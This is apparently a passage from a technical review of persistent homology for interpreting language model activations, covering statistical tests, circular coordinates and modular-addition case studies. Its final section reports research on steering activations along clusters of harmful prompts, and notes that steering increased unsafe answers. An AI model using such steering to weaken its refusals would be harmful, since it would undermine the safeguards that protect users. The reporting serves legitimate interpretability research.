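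The idealised week has a bar of length 1.082, and removing it changes the diagram by half that length, 0.541, in bottleneck distance. The loop therefore cannot vanish unless $2\delta \ge 0.541$, so at least one day must move by at least 0.27, about a quarter of the circle's radius. Movement of this size doesn't always destroy the loop. If every day moves 0.27 straight towards the centre, the bar only shrinks to $[0.63, 1.42)$.

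The theorem's bound depends on how far each point moves, which in many dimensions is much more than the movement in each coordinate. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 4,096 coordinates moves a point by about $64\sigma$, so the guarantee for the week holds only up to $\sigma \approx 0.004$. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the point for each day moves by about 3.2. Under the theorem, the ends of the bar can then shift by up to 6.4, several times the bar's length.

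### Changes the theorem does not control

One extra prompt can greatly shorten a loop's bar. Suppose an eighth point lies at the centre of the week's circle. At scale 1 it connects to all seven days, and the triangles between the centre and each pair of neighbouring days fill the ring. The bar shrinks from $[0.868, 1.950)$ to $[0.868, 1)$, losing 88% of its length, although none of the original points has moved. The theorem still holds, but it only limits the shift to 1 because the eighth point is at distance 1 from every possible partner.

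Removing a prompt has a similar effect. If Sunday is removed, the nearest remaining day is 0.868 away from it, and the theorem allows a shift of that size. So the guarantee is useful when the same prompts move slightly, but is of little use for a different sample of prompts.

The usual guarantee that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the bars doesn't apply to the nearest-neighbour graphs that Gardinazzi and colleagues used for their zigzags. Suppose a prompt's fourth and fifth nearest neighbours are at distances 1.000 and 1.001. With $k = 4$, a movement of 0.002 can swap them, which may delete one edge and add another. If the deleted edge was the only link across a gap in the ring, the loop ends at that layer. In a 32-layer model, a bar that spans the whole network can become two bars of about half the length. Researchers can check for this by adding a little noise to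 the activations or changing $k$ slightly, then recomputing the zigzag.

Finally, the theorem doesn't use labels, and neither do barcodes. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between the calendar week and the reordered week is zero, because the pairing doesn't have to match each day with itself.

### Confidence sets

Showing that a feature is stable under sampling requires a statistical guarantee. In *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013) treat the prompts as a sample from an underlying shape and estimate how far the observed persistence diagram could be from the shape's own diagram. This estimate sets the width of a band along the diagonal, and features whose points fall inside the band could be noise.

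In the simplest method from Fasy and colleagues, the researcher draws many small subsamples of the point cloud and, for each one, finds the distance to the point of the full cloud farthest from it. Doubling the 95th percentile of these distances gives $c$. Fasy and colleagues measure scale as the radius of a ball, and on that scale a loop counts as signal if its bar is longer than $2c$. The resulting confidence band covers the whole persistence diagram at once, so the researcher doesn't need to correct further for the number of loops, even if there are a thousand.

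The method sets a high threshold for a concept with few values. Suppose a cloud has 70 sentences, ten per weekday, in tight clusters at the seven points of the idealised week. A subsample of ten sentences misses any given day 19% of the time, and that day is then at least about 0.868 from the nearest sentence in the subsample. So $c$ is at least 1.74, and only a bar longer than 3.47 would count. The week's bar has length 0.541, measured in radius, so it would not count.

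With 7,000 sentences and subsamples of 100, a subsample misses a day entirely only about once in a million draws, so $c$ depends instead on how much sentences about the same day differ. But in 4,096 dimensions, the weekday loop would still fall inside the band if those differences were independent noise above roughly 0.0015 per coordinate.

Fasy and colleagues assume that the underlying shape is smooth and closed, that no part of it is sampled too thinly, and that every data point lies on it. For data with outliers, they propose estimating the density of the points and tracking the holes in the regions above each density level. A small fraction of outliers barely changes the density, so the persistence diagram barely changes either. But they compute the density on a grid, and a grid with only ten positions per axis would have $10^{20}$ positions in 20 dimensions.

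The band also applies the same threshold to every loop. García-Redondo and colleagues point out that loops created at larger scales tend to have longer bars, so a compact loop in a dense region can fall inside the band while an accidental loop in a sparse region falls outside it. Fasy and colleagues accept that some points near the diagonal may represent interesting structure.

### A null distribution for single loops

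Testing one loop at a time requires knowing what bars look like in a point cloud without structure. This seemed to depend on how the points were distributed, which nobody knows for activations. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, conjecture that the distribution hardly matters when bars are measured by the ratio $\pi = d/b$ of death to birth instead of by length. They found that the ratios of accidental holes, after a suitable transformation, followed nearly the same curve in almost every cloud they tried.

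For Vietoris-Rips filtrations, their formula for the p-value simplifies to a power of the ratio:

$$p = \pi^{-c}, \qquad c \approx \frac{0.561}{G},$$

where $G$ is the geometric mean of $\ln \pi$ over all the loops in the barcode. This $c$ is unrelated to the width of the band above. Most loops in a large barcode are accidental, so $G$ measures the typical size of accidental loops in that particular cloud.

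The week's loop has a ratio of 2.25. In a cloud where $G = 0.05$, $c \approx 11.2$ and the loop's $p \approx 0.00011$. But if the week's loop is the only one in the barcode, $G$ is computed from that loop alone, and $p$ is 0.57 whatever its ratio. A cloud of seven weekday activations therefore can't be tested this way.

The ratio helps distinguish a ring from an arc whose ends nearly meet. Bobrowski and Skraba sampled 1,000 points from a flat ring of outer radius 1 with a strip cut out, which left no true hole. The points still produced a long bar, but the loop appeared later because edges had to bridge the cut. Once the strip was about 0.15 wide, the test rejected the false loop every time, but it often accepted the loop when the cut was very narrow. A model's activations for the months could produce the same kind of false loop if they lay along an arc from January to December.

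The experiments tested the rule on many shapes, including spheres and Klein bottles, as well as random paths, patches of photographs and audio recordings. Most of these point clouds had two to five dimensions and 10,000 to a million points. The rule failed for clouds with very even spacing, such as a slightly perturbed grid. Distances between activations in thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly equal, so it isn't clear that the rule would hold for activations from a few hundred prompts.

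The rule is still a conjecture, and *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) presents it as something the distribution may follow. The original version leaves out clusters because they are all born at scale 0 and so have no ratio. *Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* (2023) extends the rule to clusters by counting each one only after it reaches a minimum size.

### Null clouds for transformers

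A loop too large to be an accident could still come from the prompts or the general shape of activations. Testing for this requires control point clouds that share the suspected cause but lack the structure of interest.

A closer control than the Gaussian cloud of Malhotra and colleagues also matches the covariance of the activations, so that the directions with the most variation are the same in both clouds. One can generate each control point from the activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and their mean $\mu$:

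$$y = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}} \sum_{i=1}^N g_i\,(x_i - \mu),$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. If the activations form a ring, the control has the same spread in the plane of the ring but fills in the middle. This is the right comparison for a hole. But a cloud of separate topic clusters would also differ from the Gaussian control, and accidental gaps between the clusters could be larger than any hole in the control.

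Running the same prompts through a network with untrained, random weights shows which loops come from the prompts themselves. For example, the prompts could be "hot soup", "cold soup", "cold tea" and "hot tea". Random word vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so if the untrained network averages the two words in each prompt, the four activations form a square. The loop appears when the distance threshold reaches the length of a side and closes when it reaches the diagonal, which is 1.41 times as long. Nearly every random seed would produce this loop, so it is stable across models even though none of them has learned anything.

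Permuting the labels tests whether a loop is related to its prompts. A ring of seven days in calendar order has a p-value of $1/360 \approx 0.003$ if all 360 orders are equally likely. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) tests whether two groups of persistence diagrams differ more than they do after random regrouping. One group could come from prompts about weekdays and the other from prompts about unrelated nouns. Even if the diagrams don't differ more than that, the point clouds could, because different shapes can have similar diagrams.

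Shuffling the words within each prompt, as Gardinazzi and colleagues did, controls for vocabulary.

### Thousands of loops, dozens of layers

A study with 1,000 loops in each of 32 layers has 32,000 loops to test. At a threshold of 0.05, about 1,600 accidental loops would count as significant. The Bonferroni correction, which Bobrowski and Skraba use within a diagram, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With $G = 0.05$, as above, a loop then needs the following ratio:

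| Loops tested | Threshold for $p$ | Smallest significant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 2.42 |
| 32,000 | 0.0000016 | 3.29 |

The loop formed by the days of the week has a ratio of 2.25, which is significant if a researcher tests 200 loops but not if they test 1,000. A researcher who searches every layer for any large loop could therefore miss a perfect ring of weekdays. If they instead choose the layer and loop with one set of prompts, then test only that loop with another set, they run a single test and the required ratio is 1.31.

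The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $iq/m$, where $i$ is its position in the list, and accepts the loops with p-values up to and including that one. This keeps the expected share of false loops among the accepted ones at or below $q$ when the tests are independent. It suits a survey of many loops better than a claim about one particular loop.

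Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests is awkward with control clouds. With $R$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, so reaching 0.0000016 would take about 640,000 of them. Recording only the largest ratio across all loops and layers in each control run takes less computation. With 99 runs, a loop in the real activations is significant at the 5% level if at most four of the recorded maxima are at least as large as its ratio. One noisy layer could supply most of these maxima, so it helps to rescale the ratios within each layer first.

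Neighbouring layers also share most of their activations through the residual stream. The same chance loop could therefore pass the test in 20 successive layers, so these are not 20 independent tests. No correction accounts for unreported tests. If researchers try several values of $k$, distances and token positions but report only the combination with the clearest loop, the p-value will be too small.

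### The same meaning in different words

Changes of wording have received less attention than changes of sample. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, studied whether paraphrasing commutes with moving to the next layer, meaning that switching to a sentence's paraphrase and then going up a layer gives the same result as going up first and then switching. If the two commute, the model treats the difference in wording consistently.

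The experiment used 30 pairs of sentences from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus and averaged the activations over all tokens of each sentence. At each layer, PCA reduced each average to eight numbers. The resulting grid has one point for each sentence at each layer. Horizontal edges join paraphrases, and vertical edges join the same sentence in adjacent layers. Each pair of sentences forms one square between every two adjacent layers, so $N$ pairs and $L$ layers give $N(L-1)$ independent loops, or 30 loops for 30 pairs and two layers.

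Each horizontal edge carries the vector difference between the two paraphrases, and each vertical edge carries the error vector that remains after the best single rotation from the lower layer to the upper one. The framework comes from sheaf theory, which studies when data attached to the parts of a graph fit together consistently. If the edge vectors are differences between values at the corners, they cancel around every square. Grant and Wang define the harmonic mass as the share of the total squared length that cannot come from such differences. Random edge vectors would give 0.25 for two layers.

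They compared it with a measure of how easily a model's knowledge breaks down. To measure this, they added a random vector 0.3 times as long as the activation and counted how often the model still produced the right fact.

| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 34.3% |
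| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 36.0% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.109 | 0.067 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 0.083 | not tested | 9.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 4.2% |

With two layers, the three models with the lowest harmonic mass also preserved the most facts. The rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility was 0.90, with $p = 0.014$. The same split between models appeared with up to eight layers, and when PCA kept 64 or 128 components instead of eight. At 16 layers, Qwen had the highest harmonic mass of the five models tested. Grant and Wang say that more than six models would be needed to use the measure as a predictor. The fragile models also include the two oldest, so harmonic mass and fragility might both reflect how well a model was trained.

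There is a deeper problem with reading the harmonic mass as a test of paraphrasing. Let $u$ be the difference between two paraphrases at the lower layer and $R$ the fitted rotation. Adding the edge vectors around a square gives

$$u + (u' - R^{\top}u) - u' = (I - R^{\top})\,u,$$

where $u'$ is the difference at the upper layer, which cancels. As Grant and Wang note, only the effect of the rotation on differences within pairs contributes. But the rotation also depends on the PCA axes, whose signs are arbitrary. Suppose a layer changes nothing and the software happens to reverse all eight axes. The fitted rotation is then $-I$, the vertical errors are zero, and the harmonic mass is 0.5, twice the value for random vectors. With unreversed axes it would be 0. A small harmonic mass may thus mean mainly that the leading axes stay aligned from layer to layer.

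Pairing the sentences at random would be a useful control, since it changes the differences but not the rotation. Grant and Wang did something similar for another graph, in which rings join paraphrases of the same fact and facts that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals. They applied the fitted rotations in turn around each ring and measured how far the result was from the starting position. Shuffling the paraphrases among facts with the same relation slightly reduced this distance in all four models tested, but not significantly ($p$ between 0.10 and 0.33). With only 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.05.

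The loops in both graphs also come from how the researchers connected the sentences. The paraphrase grid has 30 loops in every comparison of two layers, regardless of the activations, and filling its squares with triangles removes them all. A low harmonic mass therefore doesn't show that a hole in a cloud of prompts would survive rewording.

Grant and Wang also looked for the directions in which paraphrases differ least, which could help test such a hole. Using only 20 of these directions, they matched a reworded fact to the right one among facts of the same relation 81.6% of the time, averaged over eight models, compared with 64.5% for the full activations. A barcode computed in these directions would contain less noise from wording. But the directions partly depend on the collection of paraphrases, and the average fell to between 56% and 60% when the initial projection came from other collections.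 A loop found in these directions would therefore need testing with paraphrases that weren't used to choose the directions.

A more direct test is to write the weekday prompts in several templates and compute a separate barcode for each. Averaging each day's activations over all templates reduces noise, but it can produce a clear ring even if the ring is missing from every individual template's barcode. For example, with $\sigma = 0.1$ in 4,096 dimensions, noise can easily hide the ring when there is one sentence per day, whereas averaging 100 sentences per day gives a bar of roughly $[1.25, 2.15)$.

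### Other seeds and other models

Two models trained from different random seeds don't share coordinates, so a loop won't necessarily lie in the same place in both. Persistent extension can still compare them if both receive the same prompts. The loops have to involve the same prompts in the same order, because even random point clouds have many loops.

If two models each arrange the seven days in a ring, the chance that the orders agree by luck is 1 in 360. Agreement is therefore good evidence against luck, but weaker evidence that the models use the ring, since models trained on similar text may all learn the same pattern of which weekdays appear together.

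## When a hole corresponds to a concept

A researcher who finds the same loop across new prompts, layers and models still has to work out what it represents. They can start with the labels of the prompts on a representative cycle. If the cycle passes through Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, the loop may represent the weekday. But many other cycles go around the same hole, and most prompts near the loop may not be on this one. The researcher can therefore give every prompt a position around the hole and check whether this position predicts the labels of new prompts. Finally, they can change the position inside the model to see whether its answers change to match.

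### From a cycle to an angle

A circular coordinate gives each point an angle, written here as a fraction of a full turn. The method of de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson (2009), in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, uses cohomology. Where homology works with sets of edges, cohomology puts numbers on them. Let $\alpha(ab)$ be the number on the edge from $a$ to $b$. These numbers form a cocycle if they cancel around every filled triangle:

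$$\alpha(ab) + \alpha(bc) - \alpha(ac) = 0.$$

The total along a closed path then depends only on which holes the path circles. If the total around a hole is 1, the numbers behave like changes of angle, because one trip around the hole adds one full turn.

The method has five steps:

1. Build a filtration from the point cloud.
2. Find a long bar with persistent cohomology, and choose a scale within it. This calculation is modulo a prime number, such as 47.
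3. Convert the cocycle for that bar to whole numbers.
4. Spread the turn as evenly as possible over the edges.
5. Add up the numbers along paths from a starting point and keep the fractional part.

Step 3 ensures that two routes to the same point differ by a whole number of turns, so they give the same angle. Step 4 finds the value $f$ at each point that minimises

$$\sum_{ab} \big(\alpha(ab) + f(b) - f(a)\big)^2,$$

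and the coordinate of point $a$ is $f(a)$ modulo 1.

In the idealised week at scale 1, the complex has only the seven edges between neighbouring days. Let $\alpha$ be 1 on the edge from Saturday to Sunday and 0 on the others. The values around the ring sum to 1 whatever $f$ is, so the sum of squares is smallest when every edge has the value $1/7$. With Sunday at 0, the days have coordinates $0, 1/7, \dots, 6/7$. The starting point and direction are arbitrary. In a bare ring like this one, every edge has the value $1/7$ regardless of its length, so evenly spaced coordinates do not show that the days are evenly spaced in the model's activations.

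De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson tested the method on shapes with known angles. For 400 points scattered around a circle, the coordinate from the long bar closely matched the true angle. A short bar at a smaller scale instead gave a coordinate that wound around a small gap in the data. The method also recovered the angle of a rotating cube from 657 images, each a vector of 120,000 numbers, so it can work on data with many dimensions. But these images were computer-generated and lacked the noise that can hide a loop in activations.

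When a point cloud has two loops, plotting one loop's angular coordinate against the other's shows how the loops are related. A torus and two separate circles both have $\beta_1 = 2$, but their plots differ. On a torus the points fill the whole square, because every pair of angles occurs. On two separate circles, one coordinate stays constant while the other varies. Prompts that each mention both a weekday and a month could form a torus, while a mixture of prompts that each mention only one of them could form two circles.

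### Testing a name on new prompts

New prompts need coordinates in the same frame as the old ones, since a fresh calculation could start at a different point on the circle or run in the opposite direction. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018) computes coordinates for a whole data set from a few landmark points. In one example, it uses 50 landmarks, which are 5% of the data. A researcher could choose landmarks from one set of prompts and use them to compute coordinates for another. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for studying neural activity, stores its reference points with the coordinates so that later analyses use the same frame.

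A flexible classifier is a poor test of whether the coordinate represents the weekday, because it could learn which angle belongs to which day for any of the 360 orders around the ring. A stricter test requires the same rotation from each day to the next. Only three orders pass, including the calendar order and the reordered week from the first section (Monday, Wednesday, Friday and so on), where each calendar day is $4/7$ of a turn after the previous one. A model could still use the reordered week to add days, since "three days later" is the same rotation from every starting day.

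Another possible test is to build the ring without one whole day, such as Sunday, and then check whether Sunday's activation falls between Saturday's and Monday's. The other six days form six gaps, so the chance of success by luck is 1 in 6.

To intervene, let $c(\theta)$ be the average activation of prompts at angle $\theta$. Replacing an activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - c(\theta) + c(\theta')$$

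moves it around the loop and leaves the rest unchanged. If a prompt asks which day comes two days after Monday, moving Monday's activation to Thursday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. But this swap could work even if the model stored seven unrelated points. It would be better evidence for the ring if one rotation, fitted on some of the days, also advanced the answer correctly for the others. Moving the activation equally far in a direction away from the ring provides a control.

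### When a representation has its concept's shape

In theory, a cyclic concept should form a loop. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. They assume that an activation is a sum of parts, one for each concept present in the input, and that the direction of each part depends on the concept's value. If the map from values to directions is continuous and one-to-one, and the set of values is compact (roughly, bounded and without missing endpoints), then the directions have the same topology as the values. This is because, by a standard theorem, the inverse map is also continuous under these conditions, so the map cannot tear the set or glue parts of it together. A circle of values therefore gives a loop, and an interval gives an open curve.

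Each premise can fail. For example, the map from months to activations is not one-to-one if a model represents months only by their temperature. April and October would then share a point, and the yearly circle would fold into a line with no loop. If only two opposite months shared a point, the circle would become a figure eight with two loops.

Continuity fails if the model places 31 December far from 1 January, which turns the circle of dates into an arc. But continuity always holds for a concept with only a few values, because every map from a finite set of separate values is continuous. For the seven weekdays, the theorem implies only that there are seven separate points. It even allows the Monday, Wednesday, Friday order, which would be impossible for a full circle of values.

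Predicting that the seven days of the week form a ring requires an assumption about distances. Modell and colleagues propose that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions decreases as the distance between the values grows. If this held for all pairs of days, not just nearby ones, neighbouring days would join first and form the ring.

Compactness also rules out the case where a continuous one-to-one map wraps an interval exactly once around a circle, as can happen with the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. With finite data, an arc whose ends nearly meet can similarly look like a closed loop.

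The theorem also applies to only one part of the activation. Modell and colleagues tested it on years in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part that represents the year. Their other main tests used colours and dates in OpenAI text embeddings, which give one vector of 3,072 numbers for a whole text rather than activations at successive layers. For these they kept only the leading principal components, and they report that the discarded components often had clear structure too.

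The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99). Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale, with recent years further apart, much better than a uniform one. Topology cannot distinguish between these scales, because the curve is an interval under either. The dates and colours lay roughly around loops in plots of three principal components, though Modell and colleagues did not confirm the loops with persistent homology.

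Whether colour should produce a hole depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Modell and colleagues treated colour as hue, which is a circle, and removed colour names with low saturation, including greys, which lie in the middle of a colour wheel and might have filled the hole. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) models colour both as a cylinder, which has a loop, and as a cube, which has none, so colour has no single predicted topology.

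### One loop for many concepts, and concepts without loops

Even if all the premises hold, we can use the theorem to infer a shape from a concept, but not the reverse. Different concepts can share a shape; months, hours on a clock face and compass points all form circles. Several cyclic properties can also vary together within a single point cloud. For example, a loop of dates is also a loop of months, seasons and star signs.

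*Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) deals with this by starting with a researcher's list of candidate angles and matching each persistent loop to one of them or to a linear combination. In the paper's example, which uses recordings of brain cells, a loop could reflect the direction an animal's head is facing, the direction it is moving or something else. The method can only use the listed candidates, and it cannot separate two that always change together.

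Testing whether the loop follows the month or the season requires prompts in which the two differ. For example, July is in summer in London but in winter in Sydney. The loop follows the month if the coordinate for "a July morning in Sydney" is close to the one for July in London, and the season if it is close to the one for January in London.

Many concepts form no loop at all:

| Concept | Simplest shape | $(\beta_0, \beta_1, \beta_2)$ |
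|---|---|---|
| True or false | two points | (2, 0, 0) |
| Year within a century | curve | (1, 0, 0) |
| Place on a flat map | sheet | (1, 0, 0) |
| Day of the year | loop | (1, 1, 0) |
| Place on the globe | sphere | (1, 0, 1) |

A yes/no property can appear as two clusters, but only if the gap between the clusters is larger than the typical gap between points within each. An ordered scale has the same Betti numbers as a shapeless ball, so homology alone cannot distinguish a perfect timeline from no structure. A search for loops would also miss how positive a review is or how large an object is, even if the model represents these clearly at every layer.

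### Modular addition: from neurons to a disc or a torus

In modular addition, the correct shape follows from the task. Numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so with 59 hours, $50 + 20 = 11$. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, trained small networks to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ in this way. The point clouds cover all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs, so no part of the shape is missing because of sampling.

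The networks place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $f$, the number $a$ has the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/59$. Earlier work had found that neurons in the first layer, before the nonlinear step, approximately compute

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R).$$

The phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ give the neuron its highest value. A cloud contains one point for each pair $(a,b)$ and one coordinate for each neuron with the same frequency. The formula for the cosine of a sum gives

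$$N(a,b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\phi^L - \sin\theta_a\sin\phi^L + \cos\theta_b\cos\phi^R - \sin\theta_b\sin\phi^R.$$

Suppose that the two phases are equal in each neuron, with $\phi^L = \phi^R = \phi$. The terms then combine:

$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

Since $\phi$ is fixed for each neuron, only the two brackets change from one input to the next. The cloud therefore lies in a plane, and each input sits at the sum of two points on the unit circle. Such sums fill a disc of radius 2, which has no hole.

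If the phases vary independently, the terms do not combine. With enough neurons, the cloud preserves all four quantities $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. These give a position on one circle for $a$ and a position on another circle for $b$, and all the combinations form a torus.

Strictly, phases that are only nearly equal also give a torus, but a very flat one. If the phases of a neuron differ by $2\delta$, a share $\sin^2\delta$ of its variance lies outside the disc's plane, which is less than 1% for a difference of 11 degrees. A torus this flat would look like a disc in persistent homology.

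Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures. MLP-Add adds the vectors for the two numbers before a feed-forward network processes them, and MLP-Concat places the vectors side by side. The other two are transformers, one with uniform attention and one with ordinary learned attention. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that these two transformers solve the task in different ways.

A neuron reaches its maximum when both cosines are 1, so equal phases put the maximum at $a = b$. Across hundreds of trained networks, the maxima lay on or near this diagonal in MLP-Add and both transformers, but were widely spread in MLP-Concat. Two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in example networks of MLP-Add and both transformers, while four components explained about 25% each in MLP-Concat. These are the patterns expected for a disc and a torus, respectively.

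They then computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, training each kind from 100 random seeds.

| Architecture | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | mostly disc, (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle |
| Uniform attention | mostly disc, (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle |
| Learned attention | mostly disc, (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle, with fewer discs |
| MLP-Concat | torus, (1, 2, 1) | circle, (1, 1, 0) |

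The circle in the later layers represents the answer $a + b$. On the torus, one loop changes $a$ with $b$ fixed, and the other changes $b$ with $a$ fixed. Going once round either loop takes the sum once round its circle, so both map to the same loop in the next layer. A third loop, along which $a$ rises as $b$ falls, leaves the sum unchanged, so it collapses to a point.

The disc has no hole, but it contains the information needed for the answer. Each point lies in the direction $(\theta_a + \theta_b)/2$ from the centre or directly opposite, so pairs with the same sum lie on a line through the centre. Later layers bring the two halves of each line together, which produces the circle. A search for loops in the first layer would find none, even though the network uses that layer to compute the sum.

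Persistent homology also sometimes gave a disc as the shape of the output, where the correct shape is a ring. In every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the ring was there but its hole was too small for the method to find.

The order around the circle can be unexpected too. In one network, a group of neurons had frequency 21, so the nearest neighbours of 0 were 14 and 45. Adding 1 still rotates every number by the same angle, which is the property the network needs, but a researcher who looked for the order 0, 1, 2, 3 would wrongly reject this circle.

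This experiment is better evidence that homology can confirm a known shape than that it can discover one, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a Fourier analysis to sort the neurons by frequency, which required knowing $a$ and $b$ for every point. The evidence that the shapes play a role in the calculation comes mainly from the formula for the neurons rather than from interventions.

### Rings and grids described by a prompt

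In a pretrained language model, a loop could simply reflect which words appear together in the training text. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Belief or Circuitry?* by using a task introduced by Park and colleagues (2025). They arranged 16 unrelated nouns in a ring or a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk, a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. The model had to predict a valid next word and could infer the arrangement only from the list.

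They averaged the activations for each word at layer 26 and plotted the averages with PCA. After 200 tokens the ring was only partly visible, and by 1,400 it was clear. The model also learned to predict walks on the ring faster than walks on the grid. When they mixed the two walks equally, using the same words for both, plots at 1,400 tokens showed the ring and the grid in separate, perpendicular directions.

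A numerical measure does not support the idea that a ring forms gradually. It divides the squared distances between neighbouring words by the overall spread, so it should fall as neighbours move together. Instead it rose slightly, from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, where the standard deviation was 0.076. A perfect ring of 16 points would score about 0.08, and randomly placed points would average about 1.07.

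This matters for persistent homology, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not compute. A perfect ring of 16 words has one loop, which closes at 4.7 times the scale at which it appears. A perfect grid has nine loops, one for each small square, and each closes at 1.4 times the scale at which it appears. This difference should make the perfect shapes easy to tell apart, but a score of 0.828 would mean that the ring accounts for only about a quarter of the spread, if the rest is unstructured. The ring's ratio would then drop to about 1.2, and random variation could easily hide the loop.

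The ring could also be a by-product of copying. Arditi argued in 2026 that induction heads can explain the model's performance. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If each word starts with its own random vector and attention mixes in some of its neighbours' vectors, neighbouring words end up with more similar vectors. The first two principal components of the 16 averages then form a ring, whether or not the model uses it.

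Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore took a ring prompt and a grid prompt ending in the same word, and replaced the final activation in one with that from the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for one set of neighbours. The effect extended to pairs of neighbours that had never appeared in the receiving prompt, but those pairs could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activation, so copying remains a possible explanation. A late activation also already contains much of the model's prediction.

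A more limited intervention added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations on ring prompts. It recovered 45% of the difference in preference, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses a signal for "grid rather than ring". Neither experiment moved an activation from one position on the ring to another, so neither shows that the position determines the next word.

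### Two-digit arithmetic

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) separately tested each step from a shape to its use. They studied how GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add and multiply numbers of up to two digits, always reading the activations at the equals sign before the answer. The concepts included the digits of each number, the carries and the digits of the answer. They call each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing a cell.

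| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the concept | average activations differ between values by more than chance | 89% of 1,620 cells without preprocessing |
| They form a specific shape | a named shape fits better than a smooth curve | ribbon or torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons |
| The shape belongs to the concept | its advantage grows after removal of related concepts | 253 of 1,330 cells |
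| The answer depends on the shape | removing its directions changes the answer's score by at least 0.5 | about 42% of 1,330 cells |

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all the tests, which at this stage included stricter criteria for the shape. One test checks whether a shape belongs to a particular concept, because the same shape can fit many concepts. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, for example, the final digit 1 depends entirely on $3 \times 7 = 21$. When Kumar and colleagues removed related concepts such as this product, the shape for the final digit lost support in all 30 of its cells, so they count it as inherited. That result was expected here because the product determines the digit. The result also depends on which related concepts the researchers list.

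Whether a shape belonged to its concept was almost unrelated to whether it affected the answer. The effect of removing a shape's directions was large enough to count in 41% of the shapes that belonged to their concept and 42% of the inherited shapes. Removing them lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing all the directions that separate the concept's values.

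For the main concepts, the effect was close to zero at layer 4 and usually largest near the middle of the model. Yet 88 of the 253 shapes that belonged to their concept were at the two earliest layers studied. A shape can therefore be present at a layer where removing it barely changes the answer.

Kumar and colleagues compared these effects with those of removing the same number of random directions. This is a weak control because random directions usually contain much less of the variation between activations. The experiments removed directions or replaced their contents, but did not move activations along the shapes.

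The shapes came from statistical fits rather than homology, and the two methods could disagree. A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the number. Numbers advance along its axis as their last digit cycles, so the curve never closes. If successive turns are closer together than roughly the helix's width, they join into a tube and persistent homology finds a loop. If they are much further apart, it may find no loop, even though the last digit is still periodic.

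### Steering with clusters

*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) uses persistent homology to choose the steering intervention. Ordinary activation steering takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts and adds it to new activations. If one group's activations form several distinct clusters, averaging can blur them together.

They compare harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones. They reduce the activations to 32 dimensions, compute a barcode for each group, and look for long bars in the harmful group's barcode that have no close match in the harmless group's. For each selected bar in dimension 0, they find the corresponding cluster of harmful prompts and take the direction from nearby harmless prompts to that cluster. The steering direction is a weighted average of these directions.

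Guérand and Nguyen score a direction by dividing the gap between the two groups along it by the standard deviation of all the points. In five of six models, the new direction scored only 0.001 to 0.018 higher than the ordinary one. The score cannot exceed 2 if the groups are equally large, and the ordinary direction already scored 1.95 to 1.98 in these models, so there was almost no room for improvement. In the sixth model, Gemma-2-9b, the score rose from 0.50 to 1.25. But they chose the layer with the greatest improvement on the same held-out data they report, so all six gains may be too high.

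Steering also changed the model's answers. Automated judges recorded more unsafe ones afterwards, even though Guérand and Nguyen describe the method as moving activations towards refusal. The comparison was with an unsteered model, so it doesn't show whether steering with clusters works better than steering with an ordinary difference of averages.

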